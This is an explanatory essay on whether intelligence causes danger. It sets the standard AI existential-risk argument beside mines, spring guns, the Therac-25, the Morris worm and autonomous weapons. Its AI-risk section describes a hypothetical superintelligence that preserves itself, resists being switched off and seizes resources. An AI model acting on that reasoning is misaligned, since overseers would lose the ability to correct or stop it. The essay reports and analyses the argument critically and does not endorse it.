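# Is intelligence what makes a system dangerous? Mines, autonomous weapons and the argument for AI risk

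## What does it mean to say that a system is dangerous because it is intelligent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, from playing chess to writing software. The worry that such machines could harm or displace humanity is older than the field. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 alluded to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960, to the mathematician Irving J. Good and his "ultraintelligent machines" in 1966. Since about 2000, some philosophers and computer scientists have turned the worry into an argument with premises. They usually start from intelligence, reasoning that a machine far more intelligent than any human could escape human control and cause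 human extinction.

Intelligence here means the ability to find effective means to an end across varied situations. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to shape the current argument for AI risk, uses the word similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this definition, a system can be very intelligent without being conscious or having any sense of which ends are worth having.

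### The objection

There is a short objection to arguments of this kind, and it goes as follows.

1. Some dangerous artefacts have no intelligence. A land mine is one.
2. Some highly intelligent systems are harmless. A program that plays the board game Go better than any human threatens nobody.
3. Therefore danger does not follow from intelligence.

Two more cases complete the picture: a device with neither intelligence nor danger, and a system that plausibly has both.

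| | Dangerous | Harmless in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no intelligence** | Contact mine | Pocket calculator |
| **High intelligence** | Tool-using AI agent | Go program |

A contact mine explodes when someone steps on it or drives over it. An example of the Go program is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. A tool-using AI agent plans a task and carries it out on a computer by running commands, opening websites or sending messages. How dangerous the agent is depends on which tools its users have given it, so its place in the table is a matter of degree.

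Readers could also dispute the Go program as an example, for a different reason. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, grants that AlphaGo had nothing like the flexible intelligence of humans, which carries over from one domain to another. Someone who reserves the word "intelligence" for that flexibility will not count AlphaGo as highly intelligent and will want a better example for the second premise.

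The mine does little to support the stated conclusion. "Danger follows from intelligence" means that whatever is intelligent is dangerous, and a single intelligent but harmless system is enough to refute it. The mine is dangerous without being intelligent, so it refutes the converse, that whatever is dangerous is intelligent. It is the more memorable of the two examples, but it properly answers people who feel safe around a machine because the machine is stupid.

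### What "dangerous" covers

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation, which is probability multiplied by consequence. Her example of the last is a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, each consultation has an expected cost of $5,000. Calling a system dangerous *because* it is intelligent is a claim about risk in the second sense, that is, about what would cause the harm. It can be true even when the probability of harm is low or unknown.

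Disaster researchers commonly divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is whatever feature of a thing can cause harm. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how poorly they can avoid, withstand or repair the harm. A mine's hazard is its explosive charge. The people and animals that cross the ground are exposed to it, and they are more vulnerable if they cannot see the mine and live a day's journey from a surgeon. If any one of the three is absent, there is no risk. A mine in a locked bunker that nobody enters is as hazardous as any other, but it poses almost no risk because almost nothing is exposed to it.

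Software makes exposure easy to overlook, since a program looks the same whatever it is connected to. In 2012, defective code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, uses the case to show that a program needs no malice to do damage. The case also shows that a program needs very little intelligence to do damage. The same code on a computer with no link to the market would have lost no money. Intelligence can make a system more dangerous only through the other three components, by creating a hazard, widening the exposure or leaving people less able to protect themselves.

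Dangers also differ in scale. A thing is dangerous if it can seriously hurt somebody in circumstances it is likely to meet. A catastrophe hurts very many people at once or wrecks the institutions they depend on, though societies may recover from it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh notes that writers on AI usually distinguish existential from social risks by scope and severity, where severity depends largely on whether recovery is possible. She adds that existential harm could also happen gradually, as smaller disruptions such as misinformation or attacks on computer systems build up until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

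Since a mine is dangerous only in the smallest of these senses, a defender of the AI argument might reply that the comparison is irrelevant. But a supervolcano, which is on Kasirzadeh's list of possible sources of existential catastrophe, has no intelligence either, so the objection's first premise holds at every scale. The difference in scale does affect what the defender must prove, because showing that intelligence makes a system dangerous in the everyday sense falls far short of showing that it threatens the human species.

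### Four roles for a property

"Dangerous because intelligent" could mean at least four things, depending on the role that intelligence plays in the inference.

Intelligence is not a necessary condition of danger, because a contact mine is dangerous without it. Nor is it a sufficient condition, if one agrees to call the Go program intelligent, because that program is not dangerous. Intelligence could still be a contributing cause, which raises the probability or extent of harm when other factors are present, though harm can also arise without it. Or it could be a proxy, a property that does no harm itself but tends to accompany whatever does and is easier to observe.

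The table does not rule out either of these last two possibilities. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet most smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. The same table drawn for smoking and lung cancer would therefore have real people in all four cells, but it would show only that smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. Researchers established that smoking is a cause by comparing rates of lung cancer among smokers and among otherwise similar people who did not smoke.

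Put a little more formally, a contributing cause satisfies

P(harm | intelligence, B) > P(harm | no intelligence, B)

for at least some realistic set of background conditions B, where the difference comes from the intelligence and not from something that merely travels with it. To test the claim one has to hold B fixed. The table does nothing of the kind. The mine differs from the Go program in intelligence, but also in containing explosives and lying where people walk, while the program can do nothing except choose moves on a board. A fairer comparison would take two AI agents with the same badly worded task and the same access to a company's accounts, and vary only how good they are at planning. The weaker one may get stuck at the second step where the stronger one carries the bad instruction through to the end. It is also conceivable that the stronger one would notice that the instruction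 was badly worded. Which effect is larger is a question of fact, and no example of a mine or a Go program will answer it.

A proxy can signal danger without causing it. Yellow-stained fingers are more common among people with lung cancer, so a doctor could reasonably take them as a warning sign, but scrubbing the fingers does nothing for the lungs. Intelligence would be a proxy of this kind if, say, companies gave their most able systems the widest access and that access caused the harm. A less able system with equal access would then be equally dangerous, and limiting intelligence would help only as far as it also limited access. If intelligence is a contributing cause, limiting it helps directly. Whether intelligence is a proxy or a contributing cause therefore matters in practice, whereas refuting the other two roles hardly matters unless somebody actually holds those views.

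### The standard argument for AI risk

The objection is aimed at an argument that runs roughly as follows. Researchers may one day build a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so being intelligent doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence will have goals that suit human beings. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. A superintelligence with almost any goal would therefore have reason to prevent people from switching it off and to take resources they need, and its intelligence would give it the power to succeed. Unless its makers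 gave it goals that leave room for humanity, the result would be an existential catastrophe. The stock illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills the humans who might turn it off and uses their atoms for paperclips.

Both theses are more modest in Bostrom's text than in many retellings. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is not evidence about how often real developers would produce a harmful combination. Bostrom does say in passing that a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values, but that is a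 separate claim and needs its own support.

Instrumental convergence moves the argument from what is possible towards what is likely. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present final goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents will tend to act on such reasons, but he also describes situations in which an agent would have reason to change its goals, for instance to become a trustworthy partner in a bargain. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise these instrumental reasons and act on them, which makes intelligence a contributing cause of the danger.

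The orthogonality thesis still draws criticism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) summarises it as the claim that intelligence determines how effectively an agent pursues its goals, while values determine which goals it pursues. The paper objects that in living organisms the two evolved together, because both served survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs. This seems right about animals, but it counts for less against a thesis about possible artificial agents, which need not have evolved.

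The older literature calls a superintelligence with the wrong goals "unFriendly". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the institute that later became MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He was explicit that the term described outward behaviour and did not imply a copy of human friendship inside the machine. His glossary defines an "unFriendly" AI as one whose designers did not use the principles of Friendly AI, or one in which friendliness has failed catastrophically. The definition does not mention hostility, and its first half, read literally, would cover a harmless machine whose designers had used other principles.

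The vocabulary reached a wider academic readership with *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks. In the draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the danger comes from researchers who build a working system without understanding it deeply and mistakenly believe, without good grounds, that it will be friendly. Researchers now rarely speak of friendly AI. The term gave way to "AI alignment" around 2015, according to the entry *friendly artificial intelligence* on the Alignment Forum, a website for specialists. A *misaligned* system is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its designers or users intend.

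### A conjunction of claims

Taken out of context, some sentences by defenders of this argument suggest that intelligence alone is dangerous. Yudkowsky's draft calls intelligence "the foundation of human power", and *Superintelligence FAQ* describes it as the only advantage that humans have over lions. Yet the FAQ concedes that a single human, dropped among lions with no materials for making tools, would be torn to pieces. Its answer is that a superintelligence would have the whole of human civilisation and technology to work with, which is a claim about the system's exposure.

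When the same writers explain their reasoning, they nearly always combine intelligence with something else. Kasirzadeh quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". The danger here depends on the mistaken goals and on the assumption that intellectual advantage brings power, as well as on superintelligence. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres 2017) combines the same elements in an analogy. People building a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, "simply because we are more powerful and have different values". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon condensed the argument in order to criticise it, and Häggström (2021) reproduces their version in defending it. Even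 this short version has a two-part first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that it would be out of human control.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains the danger in terms of optimisation. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against the objective and may help achieve it. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Torres gives the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as fast as possible. Its objective includes travel time but not the passenger's comfort or the pedestrians' safety. A car that is poor at finding fast routes does limited damage with that objective. The harm requires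 both an objective that omits something people care about and skill in pursuing it, and MIRI accordingly writes that a system indifferent to human concerns "may still be dangerous if supplied with enough reasoning ability".

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, adds another step to the argument. Her outline of the case begins with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. She would not need this step if superhuman ability were enough to make a system dangerous. In a version of her text titled *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, intelligence enters the argument near the end, as the reason why power and resources would be more available to AI systems than to humans.

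Some prominent sceptics accept more of this than they seem to. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that a drive to dominate is "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems", and Torres quotes him as writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom could agree with both statements. But while Pinker infers from the independence of intelligence and goals that there is no reason to expect hostile machines, Bostrom infers that there is no reason to count on benign ones.

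Critics can reject a conjunction by rejecting any one of its premises, and somebody who gives three independent premises a probability of 0.8 each should give their conjunction only about 0.51. When Yudkowsky put his case to the economist Bryan Caplan, he numbered his statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge. The objection from mines and Go programs, however, is compatible with all the premises. Bostrom and Yudkowsky can agree that mines are dangerous. They can also agree that a Go program that can affect nothing beyond the board is harmless, because it lacks the power that the argument requires.

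## Why are mines and other unintelligent devices dangerous?

A contact mine is a very simple device. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that campaigns against anti-personnel mines, describes them as objects of plastic, metal or other materials that contain explosives and sometimes pieces of metal. The explosive stores energy chemically, so the mine needs no fuel or maintenance, and the victim's weight is enough to release the energy.

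Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, a soldier who lays a mine chooses only a place, and the victim may not walk there until years later. The fuse responds to pressure, so it cannot distinguish an enemy infantryman from a farmer or a child heavy enough to set the mine off.

Many mines stay live in the ground for decades after a conflict, which is why so many of the victims are civilians, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr*. The army that laid the mines cannot recall them, so somebody has to find and destroy each one. This is especially hard where troops did not place them by hand. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) lists aircraft, rockets, artillery and drones among the means of scattering them.

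A mine will kill more civilians than a human sentry who watches the same path, can set off the same charge with a switch, and wants to spare civilians. Unlike the mine, the sentry can see that the person on the path is a child, learn that the war is over, and obey an order to go home. Since the explosive and the path are the same in both cases, the mine's lack of intelligence is one cause of the danger to civilians. But a sentry who wanted to kill civilians could go looking for them and would be worse than the mine.

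### A definition that turns on the trigger

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United Nations Mine Action Service publishes the text, and in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* an anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill somebody. The definition mentions neither the amount of explosive nor the sophistication of the fuse. Anti-vehicle mines fall outside it, though they usually hold far more explosive. So does a charge that a watching soldier fires by hand, because a person then decides on each explosion. (Mines with sensors raise further questions, which belong with the law on autonomous weapons.)

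The treaty uses separate measures to reduce the hazard and people's exposure to it. Article 5 gives each member state ten years to destroy the mines in its ground, with extensions of up to ten years at a time. Until then, the state must mark, monitor and fence the area to keep civilians out. Land counts as a "mined area" even if people only suspect it contains mines. This definition is sensible because a farmer who doesn't know which of three fields contains a mine loses the use of all three.

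Five states have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, which was 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to MAG, an organisation that works on landmines. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now binds 162 states.

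All five governments pointed to Russia, which never joined the treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapons. Because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Abramson reports that the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension.

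The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* quotes Poland's deputy defence minister, who answers humanitarian critics by saying that Poland will keep its mines in reserve and lay them only under a realistic threat of Russian aggression. ABC Color's *Polonia volverá a fabricar y usar minas antipersonas* (2026) reports that Poland also says the new mines will destroy themselves and that it will map its minefields precisely. Self-destruction would shorten the time a mine stays dangerous, and maps would make clearance easier, but neither changes what triggers a mine. A migrant crossing from Belarus on foot would set off a live mine just as a soldier would, a risk that critics in Poland have raised.

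Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that the mines would serve their military purpose. She argues in The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* that the war in Ukraine revolves around drones, and mines do nothing against them. Her point is fair for air attacks, but it doesn't settle whether mines would slow infantry, as the departing governments hope.

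### The casualties of 2025

The latest edition of the campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, was published on 24 November 2026. It records at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026). Of these, 1,955 died, 4,930 survived with injuries, and the outcome for the other 44 is unknown. The total had fallen from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again.

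These figures also include victims of other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, so they overstate the toll of mines alone. Improvised mines that the victim sets off caused 1,530 of the casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. But many incidents go unrecorded, and the campaign's experts believe the true total is higher.

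At least 5,078 of the 6,929 casualties (73%) were civilians. Press reports often put the share at 84% of all casualties, but that figure covers only the casualties whose status the researchers could establish, as The Insider makes clear. Half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

At least 65 countries and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination with anti-personnel or improvised mines. Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties, for different reasons. In Myanmar, 1,891 people were killed or injured, and the hazard was growing because the army and its opponents are still laying mines. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% to 1,602 as civilians went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Much of the ordnance there had been in the ground for years, and it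 hurt more people mainly because more people walked and farmed on that land.

Ukraine, by contrast, recorded 275 casualties, although its government calls it the most heavily mined country in the world. Many of the mines are presumably near the front, where few civilians remain, but incomplete wartime records may also explain part of the low figure. Either way, the number of mines is a poor measure of harm unless one also counts the people who cross the mined ground.

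Some people are also more vulnerable than others. Children are more likely than adults to pick up explosives deliberately, often because they mistake them for toys.

### The chance of stepping on a mine

A small invented example puts these pieces together. Suppose that a field holds one mine per 100 square metres, scattered at random. A walker crosses it without being able to see the mines, and his steps cover 10 square metres in all. Write *ρ* for the density of mines and *A* for the area that his steps cover. The expected number of mines under his feet is

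*ρA* = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

If the mines lie independently of one another, their number in a given area follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. The chance of stepping on at least one is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*ρA*) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 0.1 because a few possible routes contain two mines or more, and a walker who has already stepped on one is no more of a casualty for the second.

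If a clearance team removes 90% of the mines, the density falls to 0.001 per square metre and the walker's chance of stepping on one falls to 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. A metal detector that finds 90% of the mines would have the same effect, because the walker could step around the ones it finds.

Exposure matters just as much. If a hundred people cross the original field by separate routes, the expected number hurt is nine or ten. If they all walk in the same footprints, they step on only 10 square metres in total, and the expected number of explosions for the whole group is 0.1.

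The formula has no term for intelligence. Clearing nine tenths of the mines removes about nine tenths of the danger because the remaining mines stay where they are. For the same reason, ground that was safe for the first walker is safe for everyone who follows in the same footprints. If the remaining mines could move onto the cleared routes, *ρ* would no longer be a fixed number and the calculation would fail.

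There is good reason to say that human intelligence contributes to the danger of mines. Engineers design them, and soldiers, when they can, put them where they expect people to walk, which makes *ρ* higher on the path than in the field as a whole. But the mines themselves are not intelligent, and once they are in the ground they work without any further human decisions.

### Spring guns and the missing judgement

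Courts dealt with such devices long before the Mine Ban Treaty. A spring gun is a firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, so an intruder who touches the wire fires the gun at himself. English landowners used spring guns against poachers and thieves.

In *Bird v Holbrook*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1828, a nineteen-year-old won damages after a spring gun shot him near the knee. The defendant grew valuable tulips in a walled garden some distance from his house. After a theft he set the gun there and put up no notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. When a neighbour's peahen strayed into the garden, Bird offered to fetch it. He climbed the wall in daylight and called out to ask whether anyone was there, and when nobody answered he jumped down and set off the gun.

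*Katko v Briney* (1971) arose from a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse in Iowa. After repeated burglaries, the owners, the Brineys, rigged the gun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to take old bottles and jars, and the gun blew away part of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. The court reasoned that an owner may not use deadly force merely to protect property, and may not use a machine to do what would be unlawful in person.

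Neither court based its decision solely on the device's inability to judge. The English judges put great weight on the missing notice, and in *Ilott v Wilkes*, eight years earlier, a trespasser who knew about the guns had lost. The Iowa owners would have been liable even if they had stood in the bedroom and fired the gun themselves. Still, this inability explains why spring guns cause such legal trouble. Whether deadly force is lawful depends on who the intruder is and what he is doing, and a wire can't detect either. The jury in *Katko* heard that a spring gun could be justified against someone committing a violent felony. Under that rule, an owner's liability depends on whether the person who trips the wire happens to be committing one.

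In *People v Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California considered a pistol rigged to a garage door that had shot a sixteen-year-old boy in the face. The court rejected the argument that such a device is lawful whenever its owner could lawfully have fired. It noted that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion", and that the next person through the door could be a child, a firefighter or a police officer.

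### The Therac-25

People set mines and spring guns to injure someone, though the victim is often not the person they intended. A device can also injure people whom everyone involved is trying to help, as the Therac-25 did. This computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation.

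The machine had two modes. In one, it treated the patient directly with a weak beam of electrons. In the other, it produced X-rays by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target between the beam and the patient. Firing the strong beam without the target in place was dangerous.

At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, this happened twice in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted electrons, then moved the cursor back and changed the letter to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and one part of the program did not register a correction finished within that time. The screen then showed the correct treatment while the machine delivered the strong beam without the target. The only warning she saw was the message "Malfunction 54". Because the machine often stopped for trivial reasons, she pressed the key to proceed, and the first of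 the two patients received a second dose.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but it also had independent electrical circuits that blocked the beam when the settings did not match, so the error only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Neither machine's program was more intelligent than the other's, and the patients were equally vulnerable. The error was deadly in the Therac-25 because no separate circuit could stop the faulty program from firing the beam.

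Only eleven Therac-25 machines were in use, and each could treat only one patient at a time. But the accidents continued for a year and a half because the manufacturer at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault at the Tyler hospital until the physicist and the operator there worked out that it depended on how fast she typed. Later, a second, unrelated programming error caused another overdose at a different hospital.

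### The Morris worm

The devices described so far can hurt only people who come within range. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has no such limit. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet. The usual estimate, which was always a rough guess, is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those then connected.

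The worm had a short list of ways to get into another computer. It exploited a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail and a programming error in finger, a service that gave out information about users. It also guessed weak passwords and took advantage of settings that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. It deleted no files. The worm checked whether a copy was already running on each computer. Morris feared that administrators would defeat it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

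A program can spread across a large network without any ability to plan, provided that it can copy itself and many of the machines share the same faults. The Morris worm ran on only two families of computer, so it could not infect the rest of the network. Programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and elsewhere analysed it and began to circulate fixes within about a day. Once an administrator had closed the known routes into a computer, the worm could not find a new one, because it could try only the methods that Morris had written into its code.

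### What limits the harm

| Device | What sets off the harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | A footstep | One charge, at one place |
| Spring gun | A touch on the wire | One shot until somebody reloads |
| Therac-25 | An edit within about eight seconds | One patient at a time, on eleven machines |
| Morris worm | Contact with a vulnerable computer | A fixed list of routes, on two types of machine |

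In each row, the device follows a fixed rule linking a condition to an effect, even when the result serves nobody's purpose. People who know the rule can plan around it by fencing the field, banning the gun, putting a circuit between the program and the beam, or repairing the mail software, and the device will not look for a way past the precaution. Morris anticipated one countermeasure, but he had to do so before he released the worm. Afterwards, administrators could keep improving their defences while the worm stayed the same.

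A fixed rule doesn't limit how much harm a device can do, though. A mine with the same fuse does more damage if its charge is larger, and a worm that spreads the same way does more damage on a network that controls hospitals. Knowing the rule also doesn't make the precautions easy to carry out. Deminers have understood for decades how mines work, yet they declared less land safe in 2025 than the year before, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and a freeze on American foreign aid disrupted clearance programmes around the world.

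## What changes when a weapon can sense and select its targets?

A contact mine responds only to pressure. Weapon designers have added clocks, sensors, motors and computers to this simple mechanism, and each addition changes who gets hurt and how easily people can protect themselves.

Adding a timer is the smallest change to a mine, because it leaves the trigger as it was. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that the POM-2, a Soviet-designed mine found in Ukraine in 2022, has tripwires and a self-destruct mechanism. Other mines stop working when their battery runs out. Under a 1996 international protocol, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. In a field of 600 mines, that allows up to 60 live ones after a month and, on average, fewer than one after four months.

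### A mine that detects footsteps

The Russian POM-3 mine, also known as the Medallion, uses a seismic sensor to detect people before they touch it. Ukrainian technicians found several near Kharkiv in March 2022. Rockets fired from a truck carry the mines 5 to 15 kilometres, and each one comes down on a parachute and pushes its sensor into the soil. *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* (F. and Jenzen-Jones, 2022) describes how the mine compares ground vibrations with stored signatures. If the vibrations resemble human footsteps and are getting stronger, which suggests that somebody is approaching, a small charge throws the warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it bursts into about 1,850 fragments. The paper puts the effective range at 8 to 13 metres, while Human Rights Watch gave 16 metres and warned that little information was public.

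Early press accounts said the POM-3's sensor could tell people from animals, and some claimed that the mine had artificial intelligence that recognised friendly soldiers. F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent confirmation of this, and they consider it implausible that the mine could distinguish soldiers from civilians with its known sensors. A farmer's footsteps shake the ground much as an infantryman's do. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, the mine may spare animals but would not spare civilians.

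The sensor makes mines more dangerous to clear. James Cowan, the head of the mine-clearing charity HALO Trust, said in April 2022 that his organisation had no response to the POM-3 and would need robots to deal with it from a distance. The walker in the earlier example, who crossed a field of hidden contact mines, put his feet on 10 square metres of ground. Suppose his route was 100 metres long, and a POM-3 fires when he comes within 8 metres. He is now in danger from every mine in a strip 16 metres wide, or 1,600 square metres, so a field with 1/160 as many mines would be as dangerous to him as the field of contact mines. A metal detector would not help, because the mine would explode before he was close enough to find it.

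The POM-3 reportedly stops being dangerous after a set period, perhaps hours or days, which would help civilians who return later. But the mines found near Kharkiv had failed to deploy properly, so a deminer has little reason to trust their timers. The Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception for the POM-3, because it covers any mine that explodes when a person comes near. Ukraine was a member of the treaty when the mines landed there, but Russia was not.

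### Torpedoes, missiles and drones

Sensing can also help a naval mine spare bystanders. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a homing torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. Its hydrophones listened for passing vessels, and its electronics were designed to ignore surface ships. When they detected a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and chased it. A merchant ship could pass overhead in reasonable safety, whereas a contact mine would sink any ship that touched it. The CAPTOR was more dangerous to submarines than a contact mine, because they could no longer escape just by avoiding contact.

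Air-defence systems have to be much faster. The American Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies each track by features such as speed, height and flight path. The system also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it. Armies want this mode because several ballistic missiles may arrive together, within a minute or two of being detected.

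A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. The Israeli Harpy searches for signals from air-defence radars. Its users choose the search area and the type of signal, but they don't need to know which radar it will hit. The radar's crew can try to evade it by switching the radar off, but then they can't see enemy aircraft. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so the amount of human control varies between weapons of this type.

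| Weapon | What it senses | What it settles without a human | What people still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Pressure | When to explode | The place |
| Self-deactivating mine | Pressure or a tripwire, and time | When to explode and when to go dead | The place and the active period |
| POM-3 | Vibrations in the ground | Whether they match approaching footsteps | The area and the active period |
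| CAPTOR | Sound under water | Whether a vessel is a submarine, and how to chase it | The place and the type of target |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Radar tracks and identification signals | Which tracks are threats, and when to fire | The criteria, the mode and a veto |
| Harpy | Radar emissions | Which radar to attack, and when | The search area and the type of signal |

The table is ordered roughly from simple to complex sensing, but human control does not decrease steadily from top to bottom. A Patriot crew can stop an attack at the last moment, while the soldier who buried a contact mine may be a hundred kilometres away when a child steps on it.

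### The arithmetic of better targeting

An invented example shows how much a sensor could achieve. Suppose that a device guards a road, can fire as often as necessary, and sees 1,000 people pass, of whom 10 are combatants. If it strikes everyone, it hits 10 combatants and 990 civilians. Now give it a sensor that detects 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. On average it hits

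0.95 × 10 = 9.5 combatants

0.02 × 990 = 19.8 civilians

The sensor has spared about 970 civilians and let half a combatant through.

Although this device classifies 98% of people correctly, about two thirds of its victims are civilians (19.8 out of 29.3), because civilians on this road outnumber combatants by 99 to 1. Beside a trench where 500 of every 1,000 passers-by are combatants, the same device would hit 475 combatants and 10 civilians. Civilians would make up only about 2% of its victims there, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both places. A test beside the trench would therefore be a poor guide to what happens on the road.

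Accuracy may also change how often armies use the device. A general who would never put the indiscriminate version on a public road might well approve the accurate one. If it sees a hundred times as much use, the number of civilian victims rises to about 1,980, twice as many as the indiscriminate device would have hit in a single use. Write *n* for the number of uses, *c* for the civilians who pass each time, and *f* for the fraction of them that the device strikes. The expected number of civilian victims is

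*V* = *n* × *c* × *f*

Lowering *f* from 1 to 0.02 divides the total by 50, so the total still rises if use grows more than fifty-fold.

This doesn't prove that the accurate device does more harm overall. If each extra use replaced an artillery barrage that would have killed 100 civilians, the army would save about 80 lives each time. The overall harm depends on what the army would otherwise have done, which could have been nothing. The example also relies on a constant 2% error rate. If the enemy's fighters start dressing as farmers, or the software mistakes a hoe for a rifle, every copy of the device may make the same error until somebody corrects it.

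### The Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the Patriot's signal, probably because it had lost power. The computer's criteria for these missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

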